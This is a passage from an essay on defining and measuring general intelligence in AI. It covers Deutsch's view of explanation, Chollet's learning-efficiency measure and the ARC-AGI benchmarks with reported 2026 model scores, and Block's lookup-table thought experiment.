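where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) its complexity. E counts as hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. Suppose a theory gets 80 per cent of observations right, and an extra clause would bring it to 90 per cent. The clause adds about 0.12 to the first term (using natural logarithms). If it adds more than that to the complexity, the original theory stands, and if it adds less, the theory was not hard to vary after all. The answer depends on the choice of k, and *Evaluating Explanations* describes the right measure of simplicity as an open question in its field.

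Another problem with counting edits is that an examiner has to understand a theory to tell which edits change what it asserts about the world and which change only its wording. Replacing Demeter with Hera leaves both terms of the score roughly unchanged, which seems to show what is wrong with the myth. But replacing "tilted" with "slanted" in the modern theory also leaves them unchanged, and that shows nothing about the theory.

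Simplicity can't replace the requirement that an explanation be hard to vary. Elton quotes Deutsch's reply that "Demeter did it" is simple and highly variable. Defining a good explanation as one with no unnecessary parts would make Deutsch's rule similar to Occam's razor, but someone would still need to judge which parts were unnecessary. The rule is still meaningful without a measure, just as juries can apply reasonable doubt without a scale for it. But two examiners who disagree about a new theory in immunology have no agreed way to settle the matter, unlike two accountants checking a tax return.

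### All or nothing

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanatory knowledge. He holds that a being can create either every explanation that anyone can create or none at all, and he places humans in the first group and apes in the second. He argues that a program built to meet a fixed objective cannot create explanations either, so adding more objectives will never produce a general intelligence.

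The least obvious claim is that a mind has this ability either fully or not at all. Deutsch defends it with the universality of computation. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, and he counts the brain as such a computer. In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why an AGI could not be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Deutsch answered that people could add speed and memory to their brains and use a computer to imitate any special circuit the AGI had, so no thought would remain out of their reach. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his conclusion: "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers".

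Universality shows only that a person with the right additions could think whatever an AGI thinks. Computers were already universal in this sense in 1950, but they created no explanations. Deutsch therefore needs the stronger claim that the program already running in human brains has no limit of its own. He defends it mainly by arguing that nobody has given a good reason to believe in any particular limit.

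Patel tested the other half of the claim with the example of a cat that has never seen another cat open a door, yet climbs onto a counter, jumps on the handle and gets out. This looks like a conjecture followed by an experiment, and so like a limited amount of creativity. Deutsch replied that animals' genes contain very sophisticated programs for dealing with new surroundings. A wolf chasing a rabbit has never seen that particular arrangement of trees, but it still avoids them. He said this is not creativity, because the same program would make another wolf do the same thing in the same circumstances.

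That can't be the whole difference, because Deutsch allows in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that an AGI might be entirely deterministic, in which case an identical copy would also do the same thing in the same circumstances. The origin of the knowledge must matter, but watching a cat jump on a handle can't show whether evolution put the knowledge into its genes or the cat created it.

If Deutsch is right, the narrow theorist cannot exist as described. Either it only searches a range of options that its designers laid out, without creating explanations, or it could learn to book a train if it had a reason to. It seems hard to believe that a system is only searching such a range if it keeps producing theories no immunologist had thought of. The second possibility is more plausible than it sounds, since immunology draws on chemistry, evolution and statistics, and a system that could explain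 things in all of those fields would already be fairly general.

Patel pointed out that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans fall into the lowest band of a national literacy survey and have trouble adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing, as Deutsch did. Deutsch replied that some people have brain damage severe enough to prevent it, but not a quarter of the population. For everyone else, he said, the obstacle is in their "software", meaning their ideas, interests and culture. He compared it to learning a language. Nothing about his friend's brain prevents him from learning Mandarin, but he will never want to learn it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives who were forced to emigrate, however, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

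Patel was not satisfied, and cited identical twins who grow up in different families and still have similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unidentified trait might lead different parents to treat the twins alike. By his own standard this is a poor explanation, because almost any unidentified trait would do. But the twin data doesn't refute his view either, since he accepts that brains may differ in speed and memory, and the heritability of test scores is little evidence of whether there are ideas that some people could never grasp. Patel had also asked about creating a theory, and Deutsch answered mostly about learning one. A follower of Popper would see little difference, because in Popper's view learning is a kind of creation, but anyone else would think Deutsch left most of the question unanswered.

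It is hard to see what would count against the claim that people are universal explainers. Someone who comes to understand quantum theory fits the claim, but so does someone who never does, since he or she may not have wanted to enough or may lack the culture that makes the theory easy to learn. Deutsch told Patel that a related claim of his, that every interesting problem is soluble, is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong. He defends it by arguing that anyone who says something is impossible must explain why, as mathematicians have done for questions that no procedure can decide. This is a fair demand, but it puts the burden of proof on the people who suspect a limit and doesn't help an examiner determine whether a given machine is a universal explainer.

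### Chess, dark matter and fixed objectives

Deutsch uses chess programs as an example of progress away from general intelligence. He argues that every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from further narrowing the program's search to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide in the middle of a game to play the most interesting move instead of the best one, or to give up and invent a new game. A chess program can't consider these options because it plays so well by excluding them.

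He concludes that an AGI has no specifiable functionality, meaning "no fixed, testable criterion for what shall be a successful output". The full version of *Creative Blocks* illustrates this with a program meant to explain dark matter, the unseen mass astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. If the programmers could list the acceptable explanations beforehand, they would already have made the discovery.

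In a forum discussion of the essay *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one reader objects that programmers could specify a test without knowing the answer. A program could generate hypotheses at random, work out their consequences and keep those that fit the data, so the reader concludes that creativity is just search. Another reader replies that this is like saying dark matter is just physics. The reply is good but incomplete. There are far too many hypotheses to try them all, and fitting the data is not enough, since the Persephone myth does that too. Deutsch would add that people revise their standards of criticism, so even the program's own test could not be final.

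Deutsch therefore concludes that adding functions to a program doesn't make it general. A program with a thousand functions meets a thousand specifications, but by definition none of them covers a new problem. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of one of Siskin's talks, lists the point that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. On this view, a program that performs many tasks could take over one profession after another without coming any closer to AGI.

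Human evolution is a difficulty for this argument. Natural selection had a fixed criterion, leaving more descendants, and involved no understanding, but it produced people. A system therefore need not have a fixed objective just because the process that built it had one. Deutsch's own account of how people evolved makes the difficulty worse. He argues that early humans evolved larger brains because copying what their elders knew helped them leave more descendants. He rules out invention as the reason because they hardly invented anything. If he is right, selection for good copying produced creativity as a side effect. Training a neural network to predict what people write is also, in a sense, selection for good copying, and nothing in the chess example shows that it couldn't have the same side effect.

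Deutsch considers whether people could evolve an AGI from a population of ape-like programs. He objects that the experiment would be deeply immoral because it might cause enormous suffering, but he doesn't say that it would fail. In *Creative Blocks*, he writes that developing AGI is entirely a matter of philosophy, and that nobody can even begin without Popper's theory of knowledge. That claim fits awkwardly with his response to the experiment, because evolution began without Popper's theory.

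Engineers have also built abilities that they did not first understand. In 2020, Elton used questions such as what would happen if someone poured bleach into a car's fuel tank, which he thought people answer by applying explanatory theories. GPT-2, a language model, was very bad at such questions. GPT-3 was much better, though it still made mistakes, and nobody had programmed a theory of fuel tanks into it. Deutsch's side can reply that training can supply this ability because people already know the right answers. That reply is consistent, but it gives up the general claim that engineers must understand an ability before they can build it, and keeps the claim only for the ability to create explanations. The only evidence for this narrower claim so far is that nobody had built that ability by 2012.

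*Creative Blocks* gives another reason to expect a single missing idea. Humans can create explanations and chimpanzees cannot, yet their DNA differs only slightly, so the information needed for the ability must be small. A reader in the forum discussion points out that this shows only that little separates a human from a chimpanzee. If intelligence needs four ingredients and chimpanzees have three of them, a programmer who starts with none still has to find all four.

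### Prehistoric people and young children

Someone from 50,000 years ago would score close to zero on a test of reading, mathematics or office work, and so would a three-year-old. Almost everyone agrees that both have general intelligence, and Thomas concludes that a definition of AGI should not mention current human tasks. A supporter of performance measures can reply that the prehistoric adult would have done well with a modern upbringing, and that the child will do well in time. This is surely true, but it is a claim about what they could learn, while performance measures test what they can already do.

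The same cases are awkward for the explanation measure, because prehistoric people produced almost no new explanations. Deutsch himself writes that for hundreds of thousands of years, progress was so slow that a typical generation saw none. A visitor who stayed for a century would probably have seen no new theories.

Deutsch argues that the ability was there all the same, and that people were using it to imitate one another. A child watching an adult make a fire sees the adult cut a groove in a piece of wood, gather dry kindling and put it in the groove. Copying the exact movements would not work in a new place with different wood, so the child has to guess what each step is for. Children learn to speak in the same way, by guessing what other people mean. Deutsch blames the lack of progress on cultures that trained children to dread anything new, so that by adulthood they had "in effect been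 reduced to AIs".

This account is ingenious and may be right, but it makes the broad performer's failure less clear. If a child who works out the purpose of a groove has created an explanation, then an explanation only has to be new to whoever creates it. The broad performer never originates a theory, but it deals with customers all day, and some of them must ask for things in ways it has not met before. Either it guesses what they are trying to achieve, in which case it seems to be doing what the child does, or it responds sensibly without guessing. If a machine can do that, then perhaps prehistoric people could too, and their imitation no longer proves that they were creative.

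In 2019 Deutsch could avoid this choice by pointing out that no AI could imitate new and complex behaviour. That is harder in December 2026, when agents complete unfamiliar software projects that would take a skilled person a day. He could still say that the agents have seen so much human work that little in these projects is really new to them. That reply doesn't work for the child, who has seen very little, and this difference in experience may matter more than the imitation.

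### Intelligence, competence and AGI

Thomas has turned this view into definitions. Knowledge is information that helps cause itself to be copied or retained. A gene for sharper eyesight contains knowledge in this sense. Explanatory knowledge is knowledge that meets three further conditions: it comes from conjecture, criticism and error correction; it supports conclusions about what would happen if someone intervened; and it accounts for observations by mechanisms nobody has observed. Evolution creates knowledge but not explanatory knowledge, so by these definitions it has no intelligence.

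Thomas defines intelligence as any measure of how efficiently a system creates explanatory knowledge, and competence as any measure of how well it uses such knowledge to solve problems. By these definitions, he says, many modern AI systems have high competence and low intelligence. The broad performer is an extreme case of this. An AGI is a non-biological system that can create and improve explanatory knowledge, limited only by the laws of physics.

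This distinguishes how intelligent a system is, which is a matter of degree, from whether it is an AGI, which has a yes-or-no answer. Deutsch tends to treat these as the same question. The narrow theorist could be more intelligent than any human immunologist and still not be an AGI, if it could never create theories outside immunology. A machine that could create theories in any field, but needed a thousand years for each, would be an AGI of very low intelligence. Thomas compares general intelligences to universal computers, any of which can do what any other can, given enough time.

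He also proposes three ways to measure intelligence. The main one, the explanatory creation rate, counts new commitments that did not already follow from what the system knew. A commitment scores points for each test it survives, with more points for more severe tests, but only if it changes the system's predictions about what happens when someone intervenes. The rate is the total score divided by the resources used, such as time. Suppose a laboratory produces three ideas in four months. One survives tests with severities of 0.9 and 0.6. Another survives a single easy test, worth 0.1. The third improves a forecast but adds no new mechanism, so it scores nothing. The laboratory's rate is 1.6 divided by 4, or 0.4 a month.

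This measure would be hard to use in practice. Someone has to decide how severe each test is, and a laboratory could raise its score by presenting one theory as three separate commitments. It is also hard to say what already follows from the knowledge of a language model trained on most of the scientific literature. Thomas reasonably presents the measures as idealised illustrations, but they show that the view can be made more precise than Deutsch has made it.

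Another of his measures counts how many "what if" questions a system becomes able to answer correctly, with the questions taken from a fixed list. A climate model might gain points when someone adds clouds to it and it can then work out the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Somebody has to write the list, however. Once they have, the measure looks very much like a test of task performance with unusually well-chosen tasks. (The third measure, which rewards changes to a model's mechanisms that survive criticism, has no such list.)

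### Is a language model's range of ideas fixed?

Thomas also argues that language models can't be AGIs as they stand. A program that fits straight lines to data will find a better line as the data improve, but it will never produce a curve. If the truth is a curve, some error will always remain, which Thomas calls unreachable. He thinks language models have the same limitation. A model's architecture, its vocabulary and the maximum length of text it can take in together determine a family of possible models, each of which assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Training picks one member of this family, but neither training nor letting the model reason for longer can add a new one.

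This is correct as mathematics, but the formal argument uses "hypothesis" in a different sense from Popper's. In the formal argument, a hypothesis is a complete rule for assigning probabilities to text. For Popper, it is a claim about the world, such as that the stars are suns. A single probability rule can produce a huge number of such claims, including ones that nobody has ever written down. The straight-line program can't express a curve, but a language model can write out any theory that fits within its length limit. A person's brain also has a finite number of possible states, and Deutsch still calls people universal explainers.

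The argument is weaker still for models that work as agents. An agent can write and run a program that simulates a mechanism it could not have followed step by step in its own calculations. If it keeps notes, it can record that an approach failed and read the note the next day. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same, but the system of model, notes and programs changes. With enough storage, this system is a universal computer in the sense that Deutsch's own argument requires.

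Thomas anticipates part of this. He agrees that external memory would change the space of hypotheses, but he counts it as an edit that engineers make from outside, not something the system achieves through its own understanding. Engineers do supply the notebook, but they don't write what goes into it, and people didn't design their own memories either. Elsewhere in the paper, when Thomas describes a conversation between a person and a model, he includes notes and tools in the person's private memory but gives the model only its fixed weights. If a notebook counts as part of what a scientist knows, the same should be true for an agent.

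A less formal worry remains. An agent that can write down any explanation may still be unable to find a good one among the bad ones, just as a typewriter can express any theory without being able to do science. Neither code nor notes guarantees this ability. We have to look at what agents produce to find out whether they have it, because their architecture can't settle the question.

Judging models by what they produce is harder than it sounds because, as Thomas explains, when a model seems to have an insight during a conversation, the person may have supplied much of it. People choose which questions to ask, notice mistakes, bring in outside facts and rephrase the problem until the answer improves. Then they publish the conversations that went well and forget the rest. The insight then belongs to the pair, and Thomas calls the model's share borrowed intelligence. This explanation is weaker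 when an agent works alone for a day, but it still applies, because a person chose the problem and decided which of perhaps fifty attempts to report. A fair test would keep all fifty, along with a record of who proposed each idea and who noticed that it was wrong.

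## Measuring intelligence by how fast a system learns new tasks

Part of the credit for a model's good answer may belong to the person who asks the questions or to the people who built the model. The developers may have programmed in the solution, or trained the model on so many similar problems that it had little left to work out. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill in both ways. We can therefore infer little about a model's intelligence from a high score until we know how much built-in knowledge and training contributed to it.

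### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it meets in a video game, along with the right move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and makes the move saved with it. With unlimited examples, this program could play any video game well, but it would be no better at handling unfamiliar situations than when it started. A real example is OpenAI Five, which practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

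Built-in knowledge can have the same effect. An engineer can work out how to solve one type of IQ question and write the method as a program. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

He therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of three other quantities. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts practising. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during practice. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is how far the behaviour that succeeds in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that succeeded in practice. In simplified form:

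Intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The full formula also weights each task by how much people value it and averages over the courses of practice a learner might follow.

Suppose Anna and Ben learn a card game that is new to both of them, and each ends up winning 80 per cent of hands. The difficulty is 0.5, and both begin with 10 units of relevant knowledge. Anna needs 10 practice games and Ben needs 100, with each game counting as one unit of experience. Anna's result is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 20, or 0.02. Ben's is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 110, or about 0.0036, so Anna comes out more than five times as intelligent on this task, although a performance test would give them the same mark. A third player, Carla, also needs only 10 games, but she has played a very similar game for years and starts with 100 units of knowledge. She does no better than Ben. (In the full formula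 she would do worse, because what she already knows also makes the task less difficult for her.)

Difficulty matters because some tasks require no adaptation. If the simplest rule that fits the practice examples always works in the test, the task has zero difficulty and adds nothing to a learner's measured intelligence. Chollet gives an example in which that rule fails. A learner sees two numbers, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true", and the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. If the next number is −0.1 and its label is "true", the rule gives the wrong answer, but a learner who remembered both examples and chose the label of the nearer one would be right.

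The units in the card game are invented. Chollet's own definitions rely on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which, like Legg and Hutter's formula, nobody can calculate. He presents his definition as a guide for designing tests and doesn't claim it's the only correct one. A language model's priors are the hardest quantity to estimate. Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing French history barely lowers a model's score for learning a card game. But the millions of programs it has read would greatly lower its score for learning a new programming language, and nobody knows by how much.

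Chollet's definition works well for young children and prehistoric people because it is meant to measure the ability to learn, not what someone has already learned or created. Both groups are awkward cases for the other two measures.

Chollet also disagrees with Deutsch about whether general intelligence is all or nothing. He thinks it is a matter of degree and always relative to a range of tasks. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest possible rules. Deutsch could answer that a person can write a program to find the longest route. Chollet accepts that tools and cooperation extend people's abilities, but he thinks they do so gradually and never make those abilities universal. For this reason he also rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to count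 every computable task, and would test machines on the tasks that matter to humans.

### A puzzle and a game

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Solving them requires only knowledge that developmental psychologists think people have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things pursue goals. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second.

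Here is a made-up puzzle of this kind. In the first pair, the starting grid has a red outline with one blue cell inside it, and in the finished grid the whole inside is blue. A solver might guess that the rule is to fill outlines with blue. In the second pair, the cell and the filling are both green, so that guess is wrong, and the filling may take the colour of the cell inside. In the third pair, the outline has a gap and nothing changes, so the rule must apply only to closed outlines. The solver then receives a new grid with four outlines, one of them with a gap, and has to get every cell of the answer right.

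ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the original but needs more steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes to solve a typical puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the original. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. Players receive no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the aim, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, which changes only when the player acts. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles.

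One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it in a trial that let the model write and run its own programs. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added rules for combat, and then a model of how the patrols move. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen.

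Both the puzzle and the game require a player to guess a hidden rule and test the guess, much as Popper described. The game is closer to explanation because something the player can't see directly causes what happens on the screen, whereas the puzzle's rule only describes how one grid turns into another. The player can also interfere with that hidden cause and see what changes. A good explanation of the patrols applies even to corridors the player has never entered, but it is still very small and has no reach outside the game.

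ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player needs to complete each level and compares them with those of a typical human who completed it on a first attempt. It squares the ratio of the human's count to the player's, so a model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1 per cent for that level. Later levels have more weight. This scoring penalises a player who tries everything until something works, but it covers only part of Chollet's formula. The action count measures experience within the game, but the score ignores thinking between moves and does not estimate priors, which the designers tried to control by making every game unfamiliar.

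### From 3 per cent to 100

Progress on these tests was slow at first. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said scores on ARC-AGI-1 took four years to rise from 0 per cent with GPT-3 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7 per cent in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. But on the new ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, o3 had scored only about 3 per cent by May 2025, while the average person scored 60 per cent, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

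Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The perfect score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
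|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize says humans can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. Many individuals failed. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI.

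Astra's run on the standard setup cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's formula doesn't include money or computing, so Astra's higher cost doesn't affect its intelligence as he defines it.

A more serious concern is that developers may have trained some of the skill into their models with practice puzzles. A company can have a model write new puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this method, and the foundation believes that something like it happened with the first two tests, perhaps unintentionally. During one trial, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours that ARC puzzles use for particular numbers, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours.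 A model with that much relevant practice has high priors, so its score overstates how efficiently it learns.

The foundation responded by keeping most of the ARC-AGI-3 games private and making them unlike the public ones. This seems to have worked for a while, since models that did well on the puzzles did badly on the games. As late as November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's success probably didn't come entirely from practice on similar games, given how few moves it needed in games it had never seen. But the scores alone can't show how much such practice contributed.

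Contestants can also design a system specially for the test. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in the foundation's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent a year before. This is impressive engineering, but a good part of the intelligence behind a purpose-built entry belongs to the people who built it.

### Did the model do it?

The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The choice of setup affected scores more than reasoning effort did. With its reasoning effort set to none, GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the adapted setup, well above its best result on the standard one.

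OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that this score came from a system assembled around the model, while OpenAI sells the model itself. The article adds that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard setup. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, was still enormous.

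OpenAI had argued for a different setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores leave out such settings to keep comparisons between companies fair.

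OpenAI has the better argument when models are compared with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier without relying on notes. This kind of memory also contains no information about the games, so in Chollet's terms it adds nothing to the model's priors. Some setups do add to them by including strategies for playing, such as one built by researchers at Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game. People had supplied part of that skill, and it didn't carry over to another game, where the model scored 0 with or without the setup.

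So Astra with its memory learns these games at least as efficiently as people do. Its lower standard score shows a weakness in deciding what to write down, which would matter to anyone who used the model without those settings. The other 30 points still count if the claim is about the whole system, because the memory is part of that system, like an agent's notebook.

### Giving up on "general"

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues propose keeping the emphasis on learning but abandoning the term AGI. They argue that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, plays badly compared with an ordinary computer program, and we call him good only because other people are worse. Evolution fitted humans to a narrow range of problems, and we don't notice how narrow it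 is because we can't perceive the problems outside it.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as the field's goal instead. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond humans. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They consider this close to Chollet's definition, but object to his calling human abilities "general" in a limited sense and to his using humans as the benchmark. Because a system that spreads limited resources over many tasks will do each of them less well, they expect specialised systems to do better, and think that predicting how proteins fold and folding laundry, for example, should be jobs for separate AI systems.

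Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already replied to the claim that humans aren't general. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. This is close to Deutsch's argument from the universality of computers. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have too little time and memory to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but "general" is still a useful word for an intelligence that can't handle every problem, just as it is for a store that doesn't sell everything.

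Their case for specialisation also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Chollet had pointed out that the theorem gives all conceivable problems equal weight, while the problems that come up in our universe are far from an even sample of them. A system could therefore be better than its rivals at nearly everything anyone will ever want done.

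The proposed measure also has gaps. Speed of learning alone doesn't account for prior knowledge, so developers can raise it by giving a system more of that knowledge. Carla, for example, learns her card game as quickly as Anna does because she has spent years on a similar one. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't specify what makes a task useful, so the problem of choosing tasks remains. And although they praise specialists, their definition would exclude the narrow theorist, which could not learn to book a train. The broad performer might come closer to meeting it, if it could learn new jobs quickly and then do them better than people.

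### Whose problem is it?

Those who favour measuring performance can ask why learning efficiency should matter. A hospital wants a system that reads scans correctly, and it would not reject the most accurate one because it needed too many practice scans. If companies can buy enough training data for every job, a system that learns slowly will end up doing them all. Chollet's best reply is that nobody can buy training data for situations nobody has foreseen, and a test of past performance covers those situations worst.

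Someone who shares Deutsch's view would object that Chollet's measure is only a better task score. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that the first two ARC tests ultimately depend on whether the output is correct. ARC-AGI-3 also counts actions, but someone still decides what winning means. A solver could also get a puzzle right with a rule that is not hard to vary, if it happened to fit the final grid.

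A system can also create explanations without learning efficiently. The machine that needs a thousand years for each theory is still an AGI by Thomas's definition, but it would score close to zero on Chollet's measure. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to it. That seems about right, because it is hard to learn a lot from a little without some understanding of how things work, though a system could understand a great deal and still learn slowly.

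Puzzles also have designers, and those who made the game tu93 knew its rules in advance and made sure that people could work them out. An immunologist has no guarantee that a problem can be solved, and often has to find the problem first. But Deutsch can't dismiss the games just because somebody else knows the answer. He credits the child who works out what the groove is for, even though the adult making the fire already knows.

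Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed that Astra built symbolic models of the games, which he had long argued AI would need to do. But he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects plenty of failures on open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI either. It says the rules and goals of its games are fixed, and it is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation, where the examiners could not write down the answer in advance.

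## Whether a system can perform well without explanations

If no system could do well at a wide range of tasks without explanations, a high enough score would be sufficient evidence that a system had them. The performance and explanation measures would then nearly coincide, and examiners would hardly need a separate test for explanations. But a system can have an explanation without having created it, as the broad performer does whenever it applies a published theory. A system might also have no explanations and rely on patterns in past cases, like the car owner who knows only that the car has trouble on damp mornings. Most of the arguments and experiments are about how well a system could perform this way.

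### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation without thinking. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one side's remarks are always sensible. The team might give the answers a consistent personality by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After each further remark from the examiner, it searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far and types the next sentence from one of them.

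Block's machine has a sensible answer to everything, but he concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant.

This proves that it is logically possible for two systems to give equally good answers in every possible test and still produce them in completely different ways, so behaviour alone doesn't show which process a system uses. Some philosophers reject Block's further conclusion that the machine lacks intelligence because of how it works. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that thinking depends only on how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, whatever happens in between. *Behaviorism and psychologism*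 accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the evidence for this is its use of language, not its inner workings. That is hard to reconcile with Block's description, in which the machine answers just as an intelligent person would. Both sides can still agree that the machine looks up its answers.

Nobody could build it, though, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block considers an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in 10^1500 ways, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A smaller version that stores a single answer to each remark would still need to cover 10^750 conversations, because the examiner's fifty sentences could still vary.

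Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair reply to a definition, but an examiner testing a real system wants to know what probably produced its answers, and a physically impossible machine is an unlikely explanation. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights can store about 10^13 bits, which is too few to hold an answer for every possible conversation. Block would point out, correctly, that memory size is a fact about the inside of a machine, so this argument uses more than behaviour. But an examiner can know how much a system stores without knowing how it works.

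With the table ruled out, a system might still perform well without explanations. Block suggests that a much smaller table combined with some tricks might converse as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. He takes the tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. A system that can't store every answer has to exploit regularities, but it could do so with thousands of rules of thumb and no explanation of why they work.

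### The same observations from different causes

A rule of thumb can be as accurate as the data allow and still lack information that an explanation would supply. Suppose that doctors check 1,000 patients for a certain protein in the blood and for inflamed joints. They find that 450 have both, 450 have neither, 50 have only the protein and 50 have only the inflammation. A doctor who finds the protein can predict inflammation and be right nine times out of ten.

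The records don't show whether the protein causes the inflammation or the inflammation causes the protein. The difference appears only when someone intervenes, for example by injecting the protein:

| Probability that Y is 1 | If X causes Y | If Y causes X |
|---|---:|---:|
| When a doctor finds that X is 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| When a doctor sets X to 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If inflammation causes the protein, injecting the protein does not affect the joints, and half the patients still have inflamed joints. The proportion is the same if something else, such as an infection, causes both. A drug that removed the protein would cut inflammation from 50 to 10 per cent of patients if the protein were the cause, and would otherwise have no effect on inflammation.

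Records of a million patients would show the same proportions, so they wouldn't settle the question either. Thomas takes this standard result from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and uses it to argue that a system can't, in general, learn from observation alone what would happen if someone intervened. Other kinds of observation sometimes help. If the protein always appeared a day before the inflammation, the inflammation could hardly be causing the protein, although an infection could still be causing both.

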